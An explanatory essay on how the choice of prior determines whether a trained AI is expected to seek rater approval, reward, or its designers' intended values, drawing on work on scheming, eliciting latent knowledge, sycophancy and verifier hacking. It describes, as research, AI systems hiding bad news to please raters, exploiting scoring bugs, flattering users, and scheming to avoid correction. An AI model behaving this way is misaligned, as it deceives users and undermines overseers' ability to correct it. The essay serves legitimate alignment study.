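# Approval, reward or intended values: how the choice of prior decides which goal a trained AI is expected to have

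## Three goals that can fit the same training data

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another, until its outputs score well on a large set of examples. The examples determine what the network does on those inputs but constrain what it does on other inputs much less, because many functions agree on every example and differ elsewhere. Machine learning researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever, apart from the data, leads training to one of these functions rather than another.

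AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers want. In this field, the ambiguity matters most when it concerns goals. A system that behaves well in training may be aiming for the approval of the people who rate it, the score recorded in training, or whatever the designers hoped the score would represent. If all three goals fit the data equally well, we cannot tell from the data which one training produced. Any expectation then has to rest on a prior, which is a weighting of the candidate goals set before seeing the data.

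### An assistant that writes summaries

Suppose a company trains an assistant to summarise technical reports. A rater reads each report and its summary, then marks the summary out of ten. Software stores the mark, and the training algorithm, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights so that highly marked summaries become more likely. The training reports are short and the raters are good, so they catch every error. The accurate summary therefore always gets the best mark, and an assistant with any of the three goals will write it.

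Now the assistant has to summarize a 300-page bridge inspection report. The opening pages state that the bridge passed, but a table in an appendix shows two cables below the legal limit, and the rater will never read that far. An assistant that aims at accuracy, as the designers intended, reports the two cables. An assistant that aims at the rater's approval writes that the bridge passed, because the rater will believe it and might mark the true summary as a mistake. An assistant that aims at the stored mark writes the same false sentence, as long as the stored mark follows the rater's opinion.

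An assistant that seeks approval can behave differently from one that seeks reward. Suppose the software has a bug that records a ten for any summary under fifty words, and the assistant knows this. Raters find such short summaries useless. The approval-seeking assistant keeps writing full-length summaries, while the reward-seeking assistant keeps its summaries to forty-nine words to get the ten.

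An AI with an approval-seeking goal tries to produce what human raters will believe or endorse, whether or not the raters are right. An AI with a reward-seeking goal tries to get a high score recorded in training, regardless of who or what produces the score. An AI with an intended-value goal tries to achieve what the designers wanted the ratings or reward to represent.

Approval and reward can differ because the recorded number may not match what the rater believes. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether AI systems will fake good behaviour in training, splits the reward process into stages. A person, a reward model (a second network that predicts human marks) or another automatic check receives information about the system's behaviour and evaluates it. Software then stores the result and uses it to update the weights. Carlsmith mostly treats these stages as one thing because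 they agree so closely during training. But he warns that systems aimed at different stages could behave very differently later on, with one trying to influence the evaluator's opinion and another trying to change the numbers in a database.

Some training has no human rater. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied coding models graded by an automatic process. In one test, a user asks for an odd number while a block of metadata shows a grader that rewards even ones, so seeking reward means displeasing the only human involved. In a transcript hand-picked as an illustration, a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model disregards the user and goes with the grader.

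### The shared world model

All three assistants in the bridge case know about the cables, what the rater will read and how the software stores marks. The usual comparison assumes that assistants with these three goals share a world model, the part of a system that represents how the world works, including the people in it, and differ only in how they use it.

A system that does well on hard real-world tasks probably needs a detailed picture of people and institutions, whatever its goal. Carlsmith expects systems of every kind to represent honesty, human values and reward in detail, so one goal can be simpler than another only in how it points to a concept the system already has. Højmark and colleagues likewise expect any capable model to represent its user, its grader and its developer, because these parties talk to it, score it and shape it.

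The assumption makes the calculation much easier because two goals can be compared without knowing the size of the world model. If the world model takes N bits to specify and the goals take a and b bits on top of it, the difference is (N + a) − (N + b) = a − b. The assumption is safest for very capable systems. A small network that has never represented its raters or its own training would have to build that knowledge before it could aim at approval or reward, so the world-model terms would no longer cancel.

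### Functions, programs and weight settings

A prior must assign probabilities to some kind of object, and three obvious candidates are functions, programs and weight settings. A function pairs every possible input with an output, such as every possible report with its summary. A program is a set of instructions that computes a function. A weight setting gives a number to every weight in a particular network, and it too computes a function. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) uses a term from earlier work, parameter-function map, for the rule that matches each weight setting to its function.

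*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses a toy system with seven binary inputs and a yes-or-no output. The inputs make 2^7 = 128 possible cases, so there are 2^128 possible functions. Once the training set fixes the answer in 64 of the cases, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) still fit. A learner that picks uniformly among these does no better than chance on the other 64 cases, because exactly half of the fitting functions give "yes" in each case. Real networks do generalise, so their training cannot weight all the fitting functions equally.

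Infinitely many programs can implement the same toy system, because adding instructions that do nothing makes a new program. The number of weight settings on a real computer is finite, but even a network with only 100 weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^1600 of them. That is an average of 2^1472 settings for each of 2^128 functions. The settings are distributed very unevenly, so a network with randomly drawn weights computes some functions far more often than others. Both papers define their prior over functions, P(f), as the probability that such a network computes f.

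A goal covers many functions, since two assistants can both aim at accuracy but word their summaries differently. The goal's prior weight is the sum of the prior weights of those functions. Suppose one goal covers 1,000 functions with a single weight setting each, while another covers one function with a million settings. Counting functions favours the first goal by 1,000 to 1, while counting weight settings favours the second by the same ratio. Counting arguments infer that training will probably give X because there are more ways to get X, and much of the dispute over them is about which of these someone was counting.

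### Odds in bits

With a prior in hand, Bayes' rule gives the comparison between two goals A and B:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds, P(A) / P(B), compare how probable goals A and B are before the training data are taken into account. The likelihood ratio, P(data | A) / P(data | B), compares how probable the data are under each goal. The posterior odds compare how probable the goals are after the data are taken into account.

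Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the multiplication into addition and expresses the odds in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that goal A takes 40 bits to specify on top of the world model and goal B takes 50, and that the prior halves a goal's weight for each extra bit. The 10-bit gap makes the prior odds 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of A. If the two goals fit the data equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the posterior odds are still 1,024 to 1.

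Data can close such a gap only where the goals lead to different outputs. An example with probability 1 under B and 1/2 under A favors B by one bit, so ten independent examples like it would close a ten-bit gap. A single example with probability 0 under A would eliminate A. The summary case is constructed to contain no examples that distinguish the goals, so the prior alone determines which goal is more probable.

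Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a property like simplicity can enter this equation. A simpler goal might take up fewer weights and leave the others free to earn more reward, in which case simplicity affects how well the model fits the data. Or training might favour the simpler of two models that earn exactly the same reward, in which case simplicity is part of the prior. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who has written much of the work on this question, told Carlsmith that these are two views of the same thing, but Carlsmith was not convinced that the distinction stops mattering. Either way, only the prior can separate goals that earn exactly the same reward.

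### The same comparison under other names

The best-studied form of this comparison comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor works out what is happening and predicts what the camera will show. Its reporter uses the predictor's work to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Humans train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can be confident of the answer.

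Two reporters do equally well in that training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents as true, such as what occupies each position in the room, into the human's terms. The human simulator uses only the video and the system's actions to infer what a human who saw them would conclude. If a thief replaces the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contrasts the two using pairs of situations with identical observations but different facts, where the human simulator has to give the same answer in both and the direct translator does not.

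Christiano had earlier distinguished an instrumental policy, which gives whatever answer will score best in training, from an intended policy, which honestly reports what the system believes. In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra used the analogy of an eight-year-old heir who has to hire someone to run a company. The applicants include saints, who want to help, and sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short term.

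| Source | Approval-seeking | Reward-seeking | Intended-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, earlier posts | instrumental policy | instrumental policy | intended policy |
| Christiano and colleagues | human simulator | no term | direct translator |
| Cotra | sycophant | no term | saint |
| Carlsmith | reward-on-the-episode seeker | reward-on-the-episode seeker | training saint |
| Højmark and colleagues | reward-seeker | reward-seeker | intent-aligned model |

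The matches are rough, and some of the differences matter. ARC's two reporters answer questions, and neither needs to have a goal. A result about them carries over to goals only if the prior penalizes aiming at human approval about as much as predicting human answers, and aiming at the intended values about as much as answering truthfully.

Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seeker cares about some stage of the reward process, which may be the rater's evaluation or the stored number. It cares about this only within an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes the system to do well, so the term excludes a system that wants reward for all time. His training saint is an even looser match for a system with the intended values, because it pursues the "specified goal", meaning whatever gets rewarded across many situations when nobody tampers with the reward process. If raters reliably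 reward summaries that play down bad news, then playing down bad news is arguably the specified goal, and a training saint will do it even though the designers wanted something else.

Højmark and colleagues define a model as reward-seeking to the degree that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. The term therefore covers models that seek reward for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to something else.

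### Why schemers keep appearing

That last group includes the schemer, a system that behaves well in training to serve a different, longer-term goal. In Cotra's example, a model that designs drugs picks up a drive to understand physics and chemistry, because early in training such understanding nearly always helps. Later it learns enough about its situation to see that its designers would train the drive away if they noticed it. So it designs drugs exactly as a saint would, until nobody can change it. Hubinger argued in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that nobody can tell such a model from a saint by its behaviour during training.

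The term "schemer" specifies why a system does well in training but leaves its final goal open. That goal could be particle physics or almost anything else that benefits from waiting. Comparing schemers with approval-seekers means comparing an enormous class of goals with one narrow goal, so the result depends heavily on how one adds up the probabilities within the class. The best-known arguments about priors and AI goals were made for this comparison. Carlsmith's version is that a very wide range of goals would make a system a schemer, while the other kinds of system need fairly specific goals. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Hubinger explains that he is comparing the sycophant with the schemer and leaving out the saint. Estimating the odds between approval and intended values requires applying the same method to a new comparison.

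Carlsmith also uses bits to show why a huge ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals may matter less than it seems. In his made-up example, there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, a gap of 100 bits. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates, 100 extra steps would close the gap, which is not many in a large training run. But the extra steps help only if something in training favours the non-schemer, so they do not help when both goals earn the same reward and nothing else favours either.

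Other candidates besides schemers fall outside the three goals. Carlsmith describes a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins and ends up pursuing gold things in general, and he expects real systems to mix several goals. Odds among the three goals therefore compare them only with each other. Approval-seeking could be 1,000 times as likely as intended values while both are improbable.

### Steps in a comparison

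Comparing the three goals takes five steps, and published arguments often skip one or two of them.

1. Check the data. Look for training examples on which the goals lead to different outputs, including any where a rater made a mistake. These change the likelihood ratio and can settle the question before a prior comes into it.
2. Name what carries the weight (functions, programs, circuits or weight settings) and the rule that assigns it.
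3. Compute the gap between the goals in bits, leaving out the world model if they really do share it.
4. Vary the assumptions, such as the programming language or what the world model already contains, and see whether the same goal still comes out ahead.
5. Compare the prior with real training. The prior from randomly drawn weights, for example, is a guide to trained networks only as long as SGD comes close enough to Bayesian inference with that prior, a condition that *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* states outright.

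## Checking whether the data already separate the goals

The bridge example assumed perfect training data, but real training data contain mistakes. Raters skim and scoring software has bugs, and either can make the data fit one goal better than another.

### The cost of a mistaken label

Suppose one training report did list a failed cable in its appendix. The rater missed it and gave full marks to a summary stating that the bridge had passed. We can score the goals on this label by treating each one as a prediction about which summary will get full marks. Under the intended goal, we would expect the accurate summary to get them. Raters sometimes make mistakes, so this prediction has to allow a small probability ε of a mistaken label. A label like this one then counts against the intended goal by log2(1/ε) bits, which is about 10 bits at ε = 0.001.

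The approval goal predicts that the label will match what the rater believes. If the system knows that this rater never reaches the appendix, the mistaken label has a probability near 1 under that goal. This single label then multiplies the odds in favour of approval by about 1,000. If the system is only half sure that the rater will miss the cable, the shift is log2(0.5/0.001), or about 9 bits.

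Christiano and colleagues make the same point about their two reporters: if the human ever makes a mistake, training favors the human simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake. They set labelling errors aside for most of their report because they think developers have many plausible ways to eliminate them, and that the direct translator is hard to learn even from perfect labels. They also expect that a method that worked on perfect labels would still work with a few wrong ones. How many it can handle depends on the method's margin, since a hundred predictable mistakes at 10 bits each add up to 1,000 bits.

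### Random noise and predictable mistakes

A labelling mistake favours approval only if the system can predict it. If 100 of 10,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong and the intended goal allows for a flat 1% error rate, encoding the labels under that goal takes log2(100) ≈ 6.6 bits for each wrong label and about 0.0145 bits for each right one, for a total of 808 bits.

- If the wrong labels are random slips of the finger, a system predicting the rater cannot foresee them either. It also loses 808 bits, and the odds stay where they were.
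- If all 100 fall on reports with bad news in the appendix, and the rater always misses such news, the approval goal loses almost nothing. The data favour it by about 808 bits.
- If there are 200 such reports and the rater misses the news in half of them, the approval goal loses one bit on each. The data favour it by about 608 bits.

Christiano gives the example of a person who glances into a room, overlooks a chair hidden behind something else, and labels the room as having no chair. The wrong label does no harm if the system has not detected the chair either, because predicting the person then gives no advantage over answering honestly. More capable systems detect more of what people miss, so the same labels can favour approval more strongly as systems improve.

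Real labelling errors are often predictable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that research in other fields suggests errors often depend on the item's difficulty, the annotator's reliability and the annotator's circumstances, although much of the machine learning literature treats them as random. Testing the system on held-back labels may not expose these errors. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns that if one mechanism labelled all the data, the test set contains the same systematic errors, and high accuracy may mean that the system has learned them.

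Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models on arithmetic using reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more likely. A program called a verifier checked each answer, and the researchers deliberately added errors to its checks. Randomly flipping rewards slowed training but barely changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also only slowed training, because the models stopped using that format and kept getting the sums right.

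Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled below its normal level. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, as the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. The overall error rate at the start did not predict which of these would happen. An estimate that 2% of labels are wrong therefore gives little information about the likelihood ratio unless we also know which labels are wrong.

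### Correcting the labels

Corrections can move the odds the other way, toward the intended goal. Suppose an engineer rereads some of the training reports in full, overrules the rater wherever the rater missed something, and gives full marks to the summary that mentions the failed cable. An assistant seeking the first rater's approval would have written that the bridge passed, so at ε = 0.001 each correction lowers the log-likelihood of that goal by about 10 bits and leaves that of the intended goal almost unchanged.

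Christiano proposed a training scheme that uses this effect. It involves two labelling processes. In the simple process, one person answers questions about what is happening. The careful process draws on camera footage, answers from many people and help from other AI systems. Developers build a small dataset from cases where they believe the simple process gets the right answer. They then build a second dataset, perhaps a tenth larger, by adding cases where the careful process has revealed an error in the simple one. Another model can generate some of the added cases as hypothetical situations likely to fool the person. A system that only predicts the simple process's answers fits the small dataset but fails on the added cases.

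The system could instead learn to predict the careful process, which fits both datasets perfectly. Developers cannot add a case where that process goes wrong unless they have an even more careful process to find it. In the bridge example, an assistant might learn to write whatever the engineer will believe, which differs from the truth if someone has forged a test certificate.

The choice between the careful process and the truth then depends on the prior. Christiano hopes the careful process will be hard to predict, because a system cannot easily simulate other AI systems as large as itself. He also needs a special training method to offset the extra description length of honest answering (10,000 bits in his illustration, against 1,000 for predicting a person). He calls the whole set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

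Two of his other suggestions are less demanding. Raters can compare pairs of answers and record a judgement only when they are confident that one is worse, so the labels count against the intended goal only where raters are confidently wrong. Developers can also combine labels from different sources. Christiano and colleagues recommend using different people who might make different mistakes, along with a small amount of extremely careful data. To predict the labels, a system then has to work out who wrote each one.

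### Scores that a system can exploit

The data can separate reward-seeking from the intended goal when the score departs from what the designers wanted, whether or not a person made the mistake. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motivations training reinforces, gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, where some of the tests are wrong. An agent with the intended goal of writing correct code loses points on those tests, so it scores lower than an agent that aims at reward, which passes them and also writes what the reward model likes.

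A formula used by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, puts this advantage in bits. It describes an idealised form of reinforcement learning that raises reward while penalising drift from the starting model:

trained probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and e^(βr) as the likelihood. If one answer earns one unit more reward than another and β is 5, the odds between them shift by a factor of e^5 ≈ 148, or 7.2 bits. This shift applies to answers, so it affects the odds between goals only through the answers those goals lead to.

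The advantage also depends on the system trying the exploit, since a bug that no training run triggers doesn't change the odds. The same essay suggests that many current models finish training without learning various hacks that would have raised their reward, because they never explored them.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting where they could compute the true reward exactly. A model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, and the true reward measured whether it cited the features that mattered. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it could not detect unnecessary ones. After 150 steps of training against this verifier, its score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training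 cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

In all ten replication runs, training with the flawed verifier led to a lower true score than exact training did, though the size of the loss varied a lot. This is evidence against the model having learned the intended goal. It is weaker evidence that the model aims at reward, since a simple habit of citing more features would produce the same result. Distinguishing between those two explanations requires tests that vary what a model believes about its grader.

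### Preference training and sycophancy

The best-studied case of predictable rater error is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Many developers train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose the answer they prefer from each pair, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then raises the score that the reward model gives the chat model's answers. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this process makes a model more sycophantic.

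They take a prompt x that contains a false belief and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer a and a correcting answer c can tilt the reward from one group to the other. Their bias statistic averages the log-odds of the raters' choices over such mixed pairs:

B(x) = average of log [P(a beats c) / P(c beats a)]

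Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, each answer has a score, and the difference between two scores sets the odds that one beats the other. If raters' choices follow this model, with unlimited data B(x) equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. Under weak optimisation, training increases agreement when this gap is positive. In general, training increases agreement when agreement has a positive covariance with e^(βr) among the starting model's answers. A few answers with extreme rewards can therefore reverse the direction of the change when β is large. The change also shrinks towards zero if the starting model almost always agrees or almost never does.

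B(x) can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10%, which are outrageous, win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But B(x), the average log-odds in bits, is 0.9 × 0.585 − 0.1 × 6.63 ≈ −0.14, so training would reduce sycophancy. Predicting the effect of training therefore requires measuring the strength of raters' preferences as well as how often they prefer flattery.

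To measure the tilt, Shapira and colleagues used a set of factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a separate model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and fell on the others.

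The reward models were fairly small. The two groups of answers also came from different instructions, so part of the gap may arise because the models score an encouraging style more highly. But other reward models are also swayed by users' suggestions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports tests of five reward models in which a user's wrong suggestion overturned between 12% and 87% of initially correct judgements, depending on the model and the benchmark.

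The 30–40% result favors approval over the intended goal, even though most prompts reward correction. A system that aims at approval would do well on both groups of prompts, because it would agree where raters like agreement and correct where they like correction. A truthful system would lose reward where raters like agreement and would have no advantage on the other prompts to make up for it. This assumes that the reward models follow real raters, which the experiment did not test.

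The pattern is weaker in data from real raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large datasets of human choices. The preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. This gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate, and those cases do not separate approval from the intended goal.

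Cases where users make false moral claims do separate the goals, but the datasets differ on them. Raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, and disfavoured it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on whose preferences a developer collected, and the general claim that "RLHF rewards flattery" is not a substitute for checking the dataset.

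### Listing the cases

The check itself is simple, if tedious. Draw a sample of training cases and write down what each goal would lead the system to output, before looking at the label. Discard the cases where all three outputs match. For the rest, record which output the training process rewarded. For the summary-writing assistant, the list might begin like this:

| Training case | Approval-seeking output | Reward-seeking output | Intended output | Which goals the label favours |
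|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater misses a failed cable and rewards "passed" | "passed" | "passed" | reports the cable | approval and reward |
| Engineer overrules the rater, and software stores the new mark | "passed", if aimed at the first rater | reports the cable | reports the cable | reward and intended values |
| Bug gives a ten to any summary under fifty words | full-length summary | forty-nine words | full-length summary | reward |

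Reward-seeking matches the label in every row because the recorded score defines both the goal and the label. As long as the system can predict how training will score it, no training case counts against reward-seeking. A list like this can rule out approval or the intended goal, but if either also fits every case, only the prior can separate it from reward-seeking.

Someone more careful than the original raters has to draw up the list, since what the raters missed can't be found from their labels. Developers can automate part of this work where they can construct examples with known answers. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and measured how often it chose the worse one, and whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. The verifier that could not detect padding chose wrongly in 21% of pairs and tended to score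 too high. A verifier with heavy random noise chose wrongly in 31% of pairs, but its errors weakened the training signal without teaching the model to pad. The list should therefore include the direction of the errors as well as their number.

The bits from the remaining cases add up to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If there are many of these cases and most favour the same goal, the prior may not matter.

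## Comparing the goals by description length

When two goals fit the training cases equally well, people usually expect the simpler one, meaning the one that takes less information to write down. Description length measures this simplicity as the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a function in a chosen language. Each extra bit halves the function's prior weight.

### Where the halving comes from

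Imagine a computer that reads its program from a tape of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and starts running as soon as it has read a complete program. A fair coin flip decides each symbol. The probability that the tape starts with the three-bit program 101 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, and for any particular program of L bits it is 2^(−L).

For these probabilities to form a sensible prior, no program can be the beginning of a longer one. If 101 is a program, the machine stops reading there, so 1011 is not a program. Each tape then begins with at most one program, so the probabilities of all programs add up to 1 or less.

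Several programs can compute the same function f, and its prior weight is the sum over all of them:

P(f) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p that computes f

The shortest program usually contributes most of the sum, so people approximate P(f) as 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is that program's length. This approximation is riskier for goals because many programs can implement the same goal. For example, 1,024 programs of 60 bits together have the same weight as one program of 50 bits.

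Nobody can compute K(f) in general. A short candidate program that has run for a long time without any output might still produce the right output later, and no method can determine for every program whether it will. Figures in bits for an AI's goal are therefore estimates at best, and most are illustrations.

It also isn't obvious what "length" means for a trained network, which is a set of weights rather than a written program. In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith describes two ways to measure it. Hubinger's measure is the length of the code if the network's algorithm were rewritten in a language such as Python. Carlsmith often prefers to count the parameters the network uses to implement the algorithm, because training has a limited supply of them. He also warns against calling a hypothesis "simple" just because it has a high prior probability, since simpler hypotheses would then be more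 likely by definition. Whether real networks favour short programs is an empirical question that depends on whether such programs occupy large volumes of parameter space.

### The choice of language

A function can be short in one language and long in another. Suppose languages A and B can each express any program. Anyone with a program in B can run it in A by putting an interpreter for B in front of it. If that interpreter takes c bits, then

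K_A(f) ≤ K_B(f) + c

The same holds in the other direction with an interpreter of d bits, so switching languages can change the gap between two goals by at most c + d bits. If each interpreter takes 1,000 bits, a goal that is 9,000 bits shorter than another stays shorter after the switch, but one that is only 50 bits shorter could end up the same length or longer.

When two goals fit the training data equally well, the shift caused by the choice of language stays in the odds between them however long training runs. Discussions of this prior often ignore the shift because it is only a constant, and enough data favouring one hypothesis will outweigh any constant. For example, if a language makes the description of the true hypothesis 2,000 bits longer, later observations that favour that hypothesis by 3,000 bits will outweigh the difference. Carlsmith says he can't tell when these constants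 matter, and he declines to assume that all the languages reflect a single objective notion of simplicity.

The shared world model, W, also acts as part of the language. The relevant length is therefore K(goal | W), the length of the shortest program for the goal that can use anything in W as a library. "Report any cable below the legal limit" is a short program if W has entries for cables and legal limits, but a long one if W has only the positions of atoms. Much of the disagreement over approval and intended values is about what W contains.

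### A pointer against a translation

Christiano's case for approval starts from a world model, W, good enough to predict people, including what the rater will type. An approval-seeking system then needs only a pointer, which is a short piece of code that picks out something W already contains, in this case the rater's answer.

An honest system has to translate its own concepts into human ones. It might represent a bridge cable as thousands of numbers for strain, corrosion and load. It then needs rules that define "below the legal limit", "crack", "recent" and every other term a question might contain using those numbers. Spelling out these rules directly takes a lot of bits, because the meanings of words contain a lot of information that no program can compress. Christiano doubts there is an obvious shorter way to specify them, though he leaves the possibility open.

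His invented figures of 1,000 bits for predicting a person and 10,000 for answering honestly come on top of a world model of N bits, where N is about a trillion:

- approval: N + 1,000
- intended: N + 10,000

The gap is 9,000 bits, so the prior odds in favour of approval are 2^9,000 to 1, or roughly 10^2,709 to 1. If each corrected label provides 10 bits of evidence, 900 would close the gap, though they would not rule out a system that predicts the correction process. These figures are not based on measurements, and there is an argument only for the direction of the gap.

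Plenty of people expect honest reporting to have the shorter description. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano reports that many of the optimistic machine learning researchers he has talked to expect capable models to generalise to honest reporting. They hope that some simple translation exists between the model's picture of the world and natural language. The instruction "Answer truthfully" is short in English because readers already know what the words refer to, but a program has to supply that knowledge or find it in W.

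### Hubinger's two read-outs

Hubinger, who worked on this problem with Christiano, examined whether an honest system could find the knowledge in W. His 2021 post *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* compares two systems that go through the same steps:

1. Build a world model of the input, in the form of basic statements.
2. Deduce further statements from them.
3. Use a read-out to turn the deduced statements into an answer.

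Only the read-out differs. The honest one, f⁺, translates the question into a logical statement, works out the answer from the deductions and translates that answer into ordinary language. The mimicking one, f⁻, treats the question as a string of characters and searches for a deduction of the form "the human answers A to question Q". It doesn't need to interpret the question, because the human inside the world model does that.

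Both systems fit the data perfectly and share everything else, so the honest system has the higher prior only if

K(f⁺ | W) < K(f⁻ | W)

Without access to W, f⁺ is much longer because it has to specify natural language from scratch. Hubinger thinks access to W may close this gap, and calls that very plausible. A world model that includes humans should contain a lot of information about how they use language, and f⁺ can reuse it.

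In Christiano's figures, f⁺ would have to recover 9,000 of its 10,000 bits from W to be as short as f⁻. Recovering 8,900 would leave it 100 bits longer, which still means odds of 2^100 to 1 against it, so coming close would barely help under this prior. The argument offers at most equal lengths and gives no reason for f⁺ to be shorter than f⁻, so something else, such as corrected labels, would still have to favor f⁺.

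In one of Hubinger's two cases where reuse fails, W predicts the rater by simulating neurons. W correctly predicts that the rater types "passed", but it has no separate entry for what "passed" means. That information is somewhere in the simulation, but f⁺ has no short procedure for extracting it.

In his other case, W does contain a simple procedure for getting from facts to words, but the procedure includes people's mistakes, because W has to predict those too. Suppose W represents raters as calling a bridge safe whenever the opening pages list it as having passed. If f⁺ reuses this procedure, it repeats the mistake and behaves exactly like f⁻. Avoiding that takes extra bits to separate the meaning of "safe" from the ways people misapply the word. This case seems more pressing for language models, which learn what words mean from text that people wrote, errors included.

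Both cases assume that each question has one honest answer. A reader objected in the comments on the post that open questions have many, and that choosing among them depends on what the asker values. A read-out that chooses well may therefore need something close to a prediction of the human. Christiano replied that a system could answer closed, factual questions first, and that people could then use those answers to debate which answer to an open question is most useful. The objection is stronger for goals than for question-answering. A summary of a 300-page report leaves out nearly everything in it, so an assistant with the intended goal has to represent what the designers would want included as well as what is true.

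### When the model of the human isn't free

A few months later, Christiano and colleagues gave an argument for the opposite conclusion. Their human simulator has to specify every concept in the human model, how the concepts relate and how to draw inferences with them. The direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the direct translator. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, is one such penalty.

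Developers could widen the difference by training a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question. A translator needs only a few concepts to report where the diamonds are, while a simulator still needs the whole human model to answer well.

This is compatible with the figure of 1,000 bits for predicting a human, because the two arguments count the human model in different places. In Christiano's earlier argument, the world model already contains the people who label the data, so pointing to them takes few bits. The vault system's predictor forecasts camera footage and may not represent the people who watch it. If it doesn't, the simulator has to include its own model of them.

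A formula in another of Christiano's 2021 posts, *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, makes the accounting clearer. An idealised human who sees observations ω answers a question q with

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here s is a possible course of events as the human conceives it, O(s) is what the human would observe if s happened, and P gives the human's beliefs. The human works out which courses of events fit the observations, and the function Answer puts the result into words. Both reporters need Answer. The simulator also needs P and O, while the direct translator needs a map from the predictor's states to the human's. The direct translator is simpler if this map takes fewer bits than P and O together.

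Christiano and colleagues then showed that their own proposal fails when the predictor gets bigger. They model both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which. P and O depend only on the human, so their length stays fixed, but the map can keep growing as the predictor does. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, a translator can count the people in a room with a fairly simple rule. That rule gets longer as the representation changes from rigid bodies to molecules, then atoms, then fields.

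Suppose, with invented numbers, that P and O together take a million bits and each layer of abstraction adds 300,000 bits to the map. The translator is then shorter with up to three layers and longer with four or more. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is unrealistic and can't go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. But they point out that the inner workings of existing networks already look complicated enough to make translation a long program.

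If they are right, a complexity penalty works best on modest systems whose concepts resemble ours, and stops working as systems become larger and their concepts less like ours. A larger predictor is also more likely to contain a good model of its raters, in which case P and O would add almost nothing to a simulator's description length. Both effects make approval a more likely goal as systems become more capable. The main counterargument is Hubinger's point about reusing W, since a better model of people also contains more of their language for the translator to reuse.

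### Carlsmith's bounds

Carlsmith approached the problem from the other end and asked how large the differences between goals could possibly be. He starts with the cost of representing a concept. GPT-4, on his rough figures, has about a trillion parameters. If it spends at most 1% of them on concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, then the average cost is at most

(0.01 × 10^12) / 10^4 = 10^6 parameters

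A goal that needed only one parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network. Carlsmith considers even this estimate conservative. He also thinks it measures the wrong thing, because the world model already contains these concepts and a goal needs only the extra parameters to point to one of them.

It isn't clear why pointing at a complex concept should take a longer description than pointing at a simple one. Carlsmith's example contrasts pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a system has both concepts, the instruction "go for that" is equally short for either.

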